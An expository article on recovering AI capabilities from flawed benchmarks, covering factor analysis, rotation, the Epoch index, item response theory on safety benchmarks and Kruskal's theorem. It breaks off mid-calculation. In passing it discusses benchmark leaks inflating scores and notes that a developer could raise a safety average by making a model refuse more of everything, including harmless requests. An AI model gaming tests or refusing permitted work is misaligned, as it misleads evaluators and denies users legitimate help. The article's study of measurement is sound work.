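# Identifying AI capabilities from several imperfect benchmarks: Kruskal's theorem, Kotlarski's identity and the problem of shared errors

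## What would it mean to recover a capability from flawed tests?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring AI models' answers. People read the scores as evidence of capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning, or of dispositions, such as readiness to refuse a harmful request. Nobody observes these properties directly, and a score rarely depends on just one of them. An arithmetic word problem, for example, also tests reading. The model may also have seen the question in training, and the marking may be wrong. Psychologists and economists have long faced the same problem with exams and surveys, and have developed theory about when several flawed scores, taken together, determine the hidden quantities behind them.

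Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested dozens of language models on GSM8K, a public set of school word problems, and on 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match it. Xwin-Math-7B and Llama-2-70B each solved 55.2% of the public problems, but on the new ones Llama-2-70B solved 54.4% and Xwin-Math-7B only 49.2%. Something besides general skill seems to have raised Xwin-Math-7B's public score. One obvious possible cause is that test questions leaked into its training data, though Zhang and colleagues think leaks explain only part of such gaps, since developers may also train on similar problems or keep the version of a model that scores best.

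*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, in which the leak is deliberate. One model is trained on general instructions plus 660 problems from GSM8K's training set. A second version is trained further on a mixture that includes 660 of the 1,319 test problems. If the second version gains on those 660 problems and not on the other 659, the leak is the cause. A single overall score for each model would not show whether the gain was limited to the leaked problems.

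### Scores as weighted sums

The simplest useful theory treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden quantities plus a remainder:

score = loadings × factors + error

A factor is an unobserved quantity, such as a capability, that helps produce several scores. A loading measures how strongly a particular score responds to a particular factor. Error is the part of a score that the factors of interest do not explain.

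Suppose a word-problem benchmark has a loading of 4 on reading, 3 on knowledge and 6 on reasoning, and that abilities and scores are measured relative to the average model. Before error, a model that is one unit above average in both reading and reasoning, and average in knowledge, scores 4 + 6 = 10 points above average. A model that is one unit above average in reading, two above in knowledge and average in reasoning gets the same score, since 4 + 2 × 3 is also 10.

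With many scores and many factors it is easier to write the whole thing in matrix form. Hu (2025), in *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models*, uses

$$X = MX^* + \varepsilon$$

where $X$ is the list of a model's scores, $X^*$ the list of its factors, $M$ the table of loadings (one row per score, one column per factor) and $\varepsilon$ the list of errors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the same equation to AI benchmarks in different letters.

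A channel is any source of scores, such as a benchmark or an AI judge that rates answers. A group is a set of channels whose errors may be correlated. Three mathematics benchmarks that take their problems from the same competition archive belong in one group, because training on the archive may raise a model's scores on all three. Hu works with three groups, each with its own loadings and errors. Errors may be related in any way within a group, but not across groups.

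Exposure to leaked questions counts as a factor if one is studying memorization, but as error if one is studying skill. In the second case, the kind of error matters. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, separates a nuisance that affects many questions at once, such as a model's tendency to choose answer A, from quirks of single questions. Lengthening a test tends to average out the quirks but not the shared nuisance.

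The equation is also a simplification. It is linear, so it puts no upper limit on scores, but percentages stop at 100. It also assumes that a benchmark has the same loadings for every model, and leaks can make this false. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model that has seen three problems of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand can complete a familiar pattern. The two models' answers to the same question then depend on different capabilities.

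The equation usually describes people in psychology, but here the units are usually AI models, so every average and distribution is over a population of models. The methods recover a set of loadings and the distribution of a capability across that population. They can estimate a single model's position in that distribution only with some uncertainty.

Kearns gives three reasons to doubt that AI models form a population in the sense the statistics require. Developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, the mix of models changes quickly, and a model's size, which is a design choice and not a capability, strongly affects most of its scores. A pattern among one year's models on a leaderboard may not hold among the next year's.

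### What a single benchmark loses

A measurement is injective if different distributions of the factors always give different distributions of scores. The word-problem benchmark is not injective, because two different populations of models can produce the same scores. In one population, half the models are one unit above average in reasoning, half are one unit below, and all are otherwise alike. Leaving error aside, their scores are +6 and −6. In the other, the models differ only in knowledge, with half two units above average and half two units below, and their scores are also +6 and −6.

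This kind of loss comes from mixing several factors into one score; error alone need not cause it. If a benchmark responded only to reasoning, and we knew exactly how its errors were distributed, we could usually recover the true distribution of reasoning from the distribution of scores, even though each score was wrong. Hu notes that a measurement with fewer scores than factors cannot be injective under the usual smoothness conditions, and that pooling measurements does not always help. For example, running the word-problem benchmark three times would reduce the noise, but all three runs would weigh reading, knowledge and reasoning in the same way.

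### Identification, estimation and naming

The unknowns are identified if perfect knowledge of the distribution of scores would leave only one possible value for them. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) describes a case where it would not. AI models are sensitive to the wording of a question. If a model scores 70% on one fixed wording, its true accuracy might be 75%, with an unlucky wording that lowered the score by 5 points, or 65%, with a lucky wording that raised it by 5. Repeating the test a million times with the same wording would measure the 70% more precisely, but wouldn't show which of these is right.

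This problem also occurs in practice. Jo and Wilson compared original wordings with rephrased ones for seven open models on eight tasks and found a systematic difference in 38 of the 56 cases, the largest being 15 percentage points. Their remedy is to ask each question in many varied wordings, and they assume that the effects of wording cancel out on average. The extra wordings identify the true accuracy because they are a different kind of data, whereas more data of the original kind would not have identified it.

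Estimation means approximating an identified quantity from a finite sample. A model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly scores 86%, but another 500 questions of the same kind might well have given 84% or 88%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* shows that estimated abilities also spread out more than real ones, because estimation error adds its own spread. If the true abilities have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, and the estimates carry independent errors with a variance of 0.25, the estimates will have a variance of about 1.25. Longer tests shrink the excess. More data reduces estimation error, but it doesn't fix a failure of identification.

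The third task is to say what the recovered factor is. Even if an analysis identifies a factor perfectly and estimates it from thousands of models, the result is still an unlabelled column of numbers. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a coding benchmark whose makers took the questions from a popular tutorial site. Its rankings barely change from run to run, but the label "coding ability" is wrong because the top models are exactly those that trained on the site.

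Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, the question of whether a measurement reflects the property, or construct, it is named after. Stanford AIMS Lab adopts a strict definition, under which the property must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Scores alone cannot establish a cause, so the case for a label has to draw on other evidence. One common check is to look at which scores are correlated. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and the two sets of scores should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a history quiz. The tutorial-site benchmark might correlate with a rival coding benchmark, and so pass the first part of this check, if both took their questions from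 the same site.

### Covariance, skewness and conditional independence

Covariance measures whether two scores rise and fall together. Suppose four models score −3, −1, +1 and +3 points from the average on one test, and −2, −2, +2 and +2 on another. The products of each model's two numbers are 6, 2, 2 and 6, and the covariance is their mean, 4. A positive covariance means that models above average on one test tend to be above average on the other. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations above 0.8 between the model rankings from three mathematics competitions.

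Covariance is useful here because uncorrelated errors don't contribute to it. If two tests load on one common factor with a variance of 1, and their errors are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other, the covariance of their scores is the product of their loadings.

Skewness measures lopsidedness using the mean of the cubed deviations. For the deviations −3, −1, +1 and +3, that mean is zero because the two sides balance. For −1, −1, −1 and +3, it is 6. (Statisticians usually rescale this number, but here it only matters whether it is zero.) A capability that most models lack and a few have in strength would look like the second list. Hu needs every factor to be lopsided in this sense because, when there are several factors, many different sets of them fit the covariances equally well. This is called the rotation problem, and lopsidedness supplies some of the information needed to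 choose among those sets.

Conditional independence means that two scores are unrelated once the factor is held fixed. Suppose 100 strong models each pass any given test with probability 0.8, and 100 weak models each pass with probability 0.2. On average, 80 strong models pass test A, and 64 of those also pass test B, which is the same 80% rate as for strong models in general. Of the 20 weak models that pass A, 4 pass B, which is again 20%. Within each class, knowing a model's result on A doesn't help predict its result on B. When the classes are pooled, however, the results are strongly linked, because 68 of the 100 models that passed A also pass B, compared with 32 of the 100 that failed A. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) treats hidden classes like these, within which three observed variables are independent, as a simple explanation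 for the links among those variables.

### What several channels can do together

Suppose three benchmarks respond to one factor with a variance of 1. Their loadings, which the analyst does not know, are 6, 3 and 2, and their errors are unrelated. The covariances are then 6 × 3 = 18, 6 × 2 = 12 and 3 × 2 = 6. One covariance alone would not determine the loadings, since 18 is also 9 × 2. With all three, the analyst can multiply the two that involve the first benchmark and divide by the third to get the square of the first loading, 18 × 12 / 6 = 36. The first loading is therefore 6, assuming that more capability raises the score, and dividing 18 and 12 by 6 gives the other two. This method does not require an error-free benchmark or knowledge of how large the errors are.

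Hu extends this to several factors at once. Three groups of four channels each can be enough to recover the loadings on five factors, even though each group has fewer scores than there are factors. To recover the loadings, the errors in each group must average zero whatever the values of the factors and the other two groups' errors. To recover the full distribution of the factors, the three groups' errors must be completely independent of the factors and of one another.

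Suppose that, in the small case, the first two benchmarks share some leaked questions, so their errors are no longer independent. If this adds 6 to their covariance, making it 24, the same calculation gives 24 × 12 / 6 = 48 for the square of the first loading. The three loadings then come out at about 6.9, 3.5 and 1.7, when they should be 6, 3 and 2. The calculation gives no sign of a problem, because three positive covariances yield three loadings whether or not the errors are independent. Testing more models would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct them.

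## What have factor analyses of AI scores found, and what can they not settle?

Factor analysis is a family of methods for fitting the equation score = loadings × factors + error when the loadings are unknown. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study human intelligence. In its usual form, researchers use it to find a few factors that would reproduce the covariances among the scores, and treat the rest of each score as error. Since 2023 researchers have applied it to AI benchmarks and have reported anything from one main factor to five. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the data, but some would remain even with perfect data because of the rotation problem.

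### The rotation problem

Suppose two benchmarks measure only mathematical skill and two others measure only coding skill, each with a loading of 1. Across models, the two skills are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, and all errors are independent. The covariance of two benchmarks' scores is then the product of their loadings on mathematical skill plus the product of their loadings on coding skill. This is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 for the two mathematics benchmarks, 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 for the two coding benchmarks, and 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 for a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark.

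One can also describe the same models by a general ability, which is the sum of the two skills, and a contrast, which is mathematics minus coding. Dividing both by √2 keeps their variances at 1. The loadings then change as follows:

| Benchmark | Mathematics | Coding | General ability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics B | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
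| Coding A | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Coding B | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, the new covariances are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 within each pair and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 across pairs, as before. In the new terms, a model one unit above average in mathematics and one unit below in coding has average general ability and a contrast of 1.41. Both descriptions predict scores of +1 on the mathematics benchmarks and −1 on the coding benchmarks.

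If the two skills are the axes of a graph, the new factors are the same axes turned by 45 degrees, and any other angle would work as well. In matrix terms, uncorrelated factors with a variance of 1 contribute $MM^\top$ to the covariances, where $M$ is the table of loadings. A rotation $R$ has the property that $RR^\top = I$, so

$$(MR)(MR)^\top = MRR^\top M^\top = MM^\top$$

If the factors may be correlated, the choice is wider still, since any reversible mixing of them will do.

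### One factor or several

With a single factor there is nothing to rotate, and the calculation that turned covariances of 18, 12 and 6 into a loading of 6 works in general. If three benchmarks have loadings λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ on one factor with a variance of 1, and their errors are uncorrelated, then

$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{12}\,\mathrm{cov}_{13}}{\mathrm{cov}_{23}}$$

The formula fails only if the third covariance is zero, and it leaves open only whether high values of the factor mean more capability or less.

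Three benchmarks provide only enough covariances to calculate the loadings, but a fourth makes it possible to check them. Suppose, more realistically, that mathematical and coding skill have a correlation of 0.6, so that the covariance is 1 between two benchmarks of the same skill and 0.6 between benchmarks of different skills. The squared loading of Mathematics A is then 1 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 when calculated with the other mathematics benchmark and one coding benchmark, but 0.6 × 0.6 / 1 = 0.36 when calculated with the two coding benchmarks. The two answers would be equal if there were one factor and the errors were independent, so at least one of those assumptions is false.

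Covariances can therefore rule out a single factor with independent errors, but at least three other explanations fit the covariances here. The benchmarks may measure two equally important skills with a correlation of 0.6. They may instead measure a general ability, with a loading of 0.89 on all four benchmarks, and an uncorrelated contrast, with loadings of 0.45 on mathematics and −0.45 on coding. This gives the same covariances, 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 within pairs and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 across them, but the general ability now accounts for 80% of the variance that the factors explain. Or the benchmarks may measure only one capability, with a loading of 0.77 on each, and have shared errors that add 0.4 to the covariance within each pair. For example, the mathematics benchmarks might take questions from the same archive, and the coding benchmarks might use the same grader.

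Every analysis with more than one factor needs a rule for choosing among such alternatives. Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. In the example, this gives general ability and a contrast. A simple-structure rotation turns the factors until each benchmark loads strongly on as few of them as possible, which gives mathematics and coding. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which loadings are zero. A simple-structure rule makes sense if benchmark makers usually succeed in testing one skill at a time, but the covariances cannot confirm that assumption.

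Researchers also have to choose the number of factors. A common method, parallel analysis, keeps only the components that are larger than those found in random data of the same size.

### From three factors to a general one

Burnell and Hao (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models, all from January 2023 or earlier, and named three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. They let the data determine the loadings and allowed the factors to correlate. According to Kearns, the factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum, and the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

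Kearns also describes two studies from 2024 that found a general factor, meaning one on which nearly all benchmarks load. Ilić and Gignac tried a confirmatory factor analysis of scores from 591 AI models, grouping benchmark tasks by abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but no factor model of this kind fitted acceptably. They settled on a general factor, which explained 66% of the variance in scores, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Ruan and colleagues applied PCA to the scores of 77 AI models on seven benchmarks, and the first component explained about 80% of the variance.

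Kearns suspected that this general factor mostly reflected model size. The thesis tests this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, using 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. Parallel analysis suggested five factors. In an ordinary factor analysis, one of the five accounted for 72% of the variance they jointly explained and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Model size alone predicted 47% of the variation in that factor.

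Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. It first stretches the scores to undo the flattening near the top and bottom of the scale:

$$\text{new score} \propto \log\frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{score}}$$

On a task with two answer options, where chance is 50%, scores of 75%, 90% and 98% become 0, 1.4 and 3.2. The last 8 points count for more than the 15 before them because they are harder to gain. The statistical model also includes a direct effect of the logarithm of an AI model's size on each capability. With both changes, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns links them to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and semantic intuition such as detecting sarcasm, and to keeping track of things over many steps.

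Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory, a stand-in for size. Two standard criteria that balance fit against complexity do favour including size. But when Kearns stretched the scores and left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So the stretching, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have split up the dominant factor. Kearns also found that removing the effect of size from every task reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which suggests that size explains only part of what the tasks have in common. And a capability can depend on size without being a mere stand-in for it, just as reading is a real skill even though children's reading scores rise with age.

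The share of variance each factor explains depends on rotation. In the mathematics and coding example, the same covariances gave either two equal factors or one factor with an 80% share. Kearns fitted the models by maximum likelihood, which does not favour one rotation over another, and gave no rule for choosing a rotation. A change from one dominant factor to two medium-sized ones is therefore weak evidence about the number of capabilities.

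Prediction is a better test, because it doesn't depend on how one rotates the factors. Kearns left out each task in turn and used the capabilities estimated from the other 18 to predict the highest scores on the omitted task. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for PCA and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat PCA on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant, and one task, Temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of that difference. Both methods did much better than size alone, so the scores contain information about capabilities that size does not.

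### A single scale for capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes a single capability from the start. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ a slope that plays the part of a loading. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

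The predictions would stay the same if we added the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Unlike a rotation, these choices affect only the units and the zero point, so the ranking of models stays the same.

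The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The main attraction of a single scale is that it can compare models that never took the same tests. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average, but some models did not fit it well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity.

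Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to essentially the same data and found one large component and a second that was "borderline significant" under parallel analysis. Models that score high on the second component are good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, but poor at vision and mathematics. Claude models often have this profile.

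This result follows partly from how PCA works. If each benchmark's weights on the two components are multiplied together, the products must sum to zero. So if the first component gives every benchmark a positive weight, the second must give some benchmarks positive weights and others negative ones. Only the size of this contrast and which benchmarks fall on each side depend on the data. After a rotation, "general capability and Claudiness" might become two positively correlated skills, one for agentic tasks and one for vision and mathematics. Both descriptions would fit the covariances equally well.

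### Which models and which tests?

The strength of a general factor depends partly on the mix of models. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The median is only slightly lower for benchmarks of different categories (0.68) than for benchmarks of the same category (0.79). These correlations are weaker evidence for a single capability than they appear. As Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out, models released years apart differ on almost every task, and this raises the correlations.

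A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose four old models have mathematics and vision scores of (20, 20), (20, 40), (40, 20) and (40, 40), and four new models have (60, 60), (60, 80), (80, 60) and (80, 80). Within each generation, the two scores are uncorrelated. Across all eight models, the correlation is 0.8 because the new models are better at both. The general factor would fairly describe progress between generations, but it would not help anyone choose between two current models.

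Zhou and colleagues argue more broadly, in the *ADELE technical blog*, that factor analysis gives a meaningful structure only if the models and tests meet certain preconditions. One is that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to achieve this for people, and AI may need a different set of tests. Zhou and colleagues attribute the conflict between Burnell and Hao's three factors and Ilić's single general factor to a failure to meet these preconditions.

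The objection is sound for the number of factors. Kearns's 19 tasks include no images, for instance, so no vision factor could have appeared. The choice of tests also affects a single-factor scale. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their method, although the models' answers would be the same. Adding people to the population causes another problem, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI models. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* gives this as one reason for replacing Epoch's single axis with four. A factor count can still be useful, but it applies only to a particular set of models and tests and cannot be read as the number of capabilities that AI has.

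### Refusal, truthfulness and harm

Safety benchmarks mostly measure dispositions rather than capabilities. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 questions in eight such benchmarks. Five of these (AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB) reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. TruthfulQA rewards truthful answers, and Health-ORSC tests how models handle potentially harmful requests about health.

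The analysis had two stages. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first estimated a separate "ability" for each model on each benchmark using item response theory, a standard method in human testing. It applies much the same formula as Epoch's, but to single questions:

$$P(\text{rewarded answer}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

$\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The formula assumes that answers to different questions are independent once ability is fixed, though questions with similar content or wording can violate this. In the second stage, the researchers ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities of the 134 models with complete grades. They used oblimin, a simple-structure rotation that allows factors to correlate.

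One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept three:

- Refusal strictness, with HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other.
- Truthfulness, with TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- Contextual harm, with AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

The clearest finding, which doesn't depend on the rotation, is that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Averaging the three benchmarks into a safety score cancels out much of what they measure, and a developer could raise an overall safety average by making a model refuse more of everything.

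The number of factors is less certain. Parallel analysis gave three factors in one version and two in another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also skipped the first stage, fitted statistical models with one to four dimensions directly to the individual answers, and measured how well each predicted the answers of AI models left out of the fit. The second dimension improved the log-likelihood, a measure of predictive accuracy, by 14,718, the third by 6,794 and the fourth by 2,286. Two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The researchers regard at least two dimensions as well established but say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three. This check also cannot determine how to rotate the factors, since every rotation predicts the answers equally well.

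The groups are also less tidy than their names suggest. Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlate at only 0.01, so if AHB measured only refusal strictness and TruthfulQA only truthfulness, their scores should be almost unrelated. But those scores correlate at −0.56, so at least one of the two benchmarks must also measure something else. In a blog post about the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they "eyeballed" the loadings to name the factors and that the names need more validation.

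Another possible explanation for the third factor is how answers are graded. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC use string matching, which searches an answer for set phrases. Language models grade all four benchmarks in the refusal-strictness group. Of the two truthfulness benchmarks, Do-Not-Answer is graded by a classifier and TruthfulQA by a text-similarity model. Sorting the benchmarks by grading method therefore gives nearly the same groups as sorting them by factor.

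This may be a coincidence. But if some models phrase their refusals in ways that string matching detects and others do not, that difference could affect scores on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC and create a covariance unrelated to harm. A factor analysis of the eight abilities would show this covariance as a factor like any other. Regrading the same answers with a different method would test this directly, because the third factor should shrink or disappear if it comes from string matching.

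### Using differences between model families

Further information can sometimes settle the rotation. One example is knowing that the factors are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose that mathematical and coding skill are each either +1 or −1, independently of each other, so that four kinds of model are equally common. General ability, the sum divided by √2, can then be 1.41, 0 or −1.41, and so can the contrast, the difference divided by √2. A model with a general ability of 1.41 must be good at both skills, so its contrast is 0. A model with a general ability of 0 has a contrast of 1.41 or −1.41. General ability and contrast are therefore uncorrelated but not independent, because knowing one helps to predict the other. Requiring independent factors would rule them out and leave mathematical and coding skill.

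Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this idea. It fails if the factors are normally distributed (bell-shaped), because then every rotation of independent factors with equal variance is also independent. Hu's method also fails in that case, because it needs factors with lopsided distributions.

The assumption that capabilities are independent is hard to defend, however, because one skill often supports another. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows capabilities to influence one another in a fixed order. Each capability depends on earlier ones and on a source of its own, and only the sources have to be independent. The paper sorts models into families, each made by further training the same base model. It assumes that capabilities affect benchmark scores in the same way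 in every family, but allows their influence on one another to vary between families.

The method first applies ICA within each family to find the weighted sums of scores that give the independent sources. The first capability depends on no other, so the weights for its source should be the same in every family, apart from scale. The weights for the second source mix those of the first two capabilities, and the mixture differs by family. But if we subtract the part that lies along the first set of weights, the remainder should be the same in every family, apart from scale. The third source works the same way. Since ICA does not order the sources, the method tries every order and keeps the one that fits best.

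Jin and colleagues applied this to six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard and four model families, two based on Llama and two on Qwen2.5. They found three capabilities, ordered from general problem-solving to instruction following to advanced mathematics.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the method cannot distinguish instruction following from a mixture of instruction following and general problem-solving, and the mathematics factor may contain any amount of the other two. Jin and colleagues chose the versions of the factors that best matched a single benchmark. This made the mathematics factor almost identical to the scores on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Their equation also has no error term, so any leaked questions or grading mistakes in MATH Lvl 5 would become part of the "advanced mathematics" factor.

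The results also depend on which families are included. When Jin and colleagues compared the main components of eight families, five were similar and three were clearly different. They began with the five similar families, then dropped one because the other four fitted a common structure better. On the project's web page, they report a further check with two more base models. The second and third factors kept their meaning, but the first, the supposed foundation of the hierarchy, became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following.

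The best evidence for the order of the capabilities comes from an experiment in which Jin and colleagues gave several base models extra training on instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following. If instruction following supports mathematics, this training should also raise mathematics scores. On MATH Lvl 5, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 23% to 28% and Qwen2.5-14B from 29% to 32%. Llama-3-8B stayed at 5%, and the analysis had also found a weaker link in the Llama families. General reasoning scores rose by only 1 to 3 points in these three models, which fits the idea that the influence runs mainly in one direction.

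This supports a causal link between instruction following and scores on MATH Lvl 5, at least for the Qwen models, but it does not show that the models became better at mathematics. As Jin and colleagues note, a model that follows instructions better may score higher because it understands the question or presents its answer in the required form.

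## How does Kruskal's theorem single out one decomposition?

Covariances compare scores two at a time and leave the rotation problem unsolved. But in 1977 the mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved that a table with three indices can be broken into its simplest parts in only one way, if those parts satisfy a certain condition.

### Three-way arrays

Take again the 100 strong models and 100 weak ones, which pass any given test with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose they all take three tests, and that results are independent within each class. The expected number of models with each combination of results is:

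| | Passed 3, passed 2 | Passed 3, failed 2 | Failed 3, passed 2 | Failed 3, failed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed test 1 | 52 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Failed test 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 52 |

This is a three-way array, a table of numbers with three indices, which here are the results on the three tests. If we fix one index, we get an ordinary table with two indices, called a slice. The left half of the full table is the slice for models that passed test 3, and the right half is for those that failed it.

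The simplest arrays are products of three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$, where the entry at position $i, j, k$ is $a_i b_j c_k$. The strong models alone would give an array of this kind, in which the number passing all three tests is 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2. The weak models alone would give another, with 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 in the same position. These add up to the 52 in the table, and the other seven entries are also sums of the corresponding entries in the two arrays.

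A CP decomposition writes an array as a sum of the fewest possible products of three vectors. (CP is short for Candecomp/Parafac, two older names for the method.) With $R$ products, or components, it has the form

$$T_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{ir}\, b_{jr}\, c_{kr}$$

and $R$ is the rank of the array. The $a$ vectors form the columns of a matrix $A$, and the $b$ and $c$ vectors form the columns of $B$ and $C$.

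We can always reorder the components, or double a column of $A$ and halve the matching column of $B$ or $C$. If no other changes are possible, the decomposition is essentially unique.

### What the third index adds

If we had only tests 1 and 2, we would know that 68 of the 100 models that passed test 1 also passed test 2, and that 32 of the 100 that failed test 1 passed test 2. Two classes of 100 models, with pass rates of 80% and 20% on both tests, would explain these numbers. So would two classes of 100 that test 1 separates without error. Every model in one class would pass test 1 and every model in the other would fail it, and their pass rates on test 2 would be 68% and 32%.

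The results of test 3 rule it out. If all those that passed test 1 belonged to the same class, their results on tests 2 and 3 would be independent. But of the 68 that also passed test 2, 52 (76%) passed test 3, compared with 16 (50%) of the 32 that failed test 2.

The same thing happens with arrays in general. As Landsberg (2009) notes in *Kruskal's theorem*, a sum of products of two vectors is never unique unless it has only one term. In matrix form the sum is $AB^\top$, and for any invertible matrix $Q$,

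$$AB^\top = (AQ)(Q^{-1}B^\top)$$

so $AQ$ does as well as $A$. The rotation problem is the special case in which $B = A$ and $Q$ is a rotation.

With a third index there are several slices, and each has the form

$$T_k = A D_k B^\top$$

where $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix (zero except on its main diagonal) that contains row $k$ of $C$. Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser (2025), in *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification*, define the CP decomposition this way. For any one slice we could mix the columns of $A$ as we liked and adjust $B$ to compensate. But the same $A$ and $B$ have to serve for every slice, and only the diagonal weights may differ. A mixture that suits one slice will usually fail on the next.

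### Simultaneous diagonalisation

If $A$ and $B$ are square and invertible, two slices are enough to find the components. Multiplying one slice by the inverse of the other makes $B$ cancel:

$$T_2T_1^{-1} = A\,D_2D_1^{-1}A^{-1}$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvectors of $T_2T_1^{-1}$ are the columns of $A$, and the eigenvalues are the ratios between the entries of $C$ for the two slices. The method is called simultaneous diagonalisation because the same matrix $A$ makes both slices diagonal in this sense. It is older than Kruskal's theorem, and *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan, 2026) credits it to Jennrich.

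For a small example, let $B$ be the identity matrix and let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad T_1=A,\quad T_2=A\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of $C$ are then (1, 1) and (1, 2). Someone who knew only the slices could calculate

$$T_2T_1^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

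This matrix leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns (1, 1) into (2, 2). Its eigenvectors are therefore (1, 0) and (1, 1), the two columns of $A$, with eigenvalues 1 and 2. Once we know $A$, we can get $B$ by multiplying $T_1$ by $A^{-1}$.

The method also works on the table of test results. If we multiply the slice for models that passed test 3 by the inverse of the slice for those that failed it, we get

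$$\begin{pmatrix}52&16\\16&16\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}16&16\\16&52\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}4.25&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

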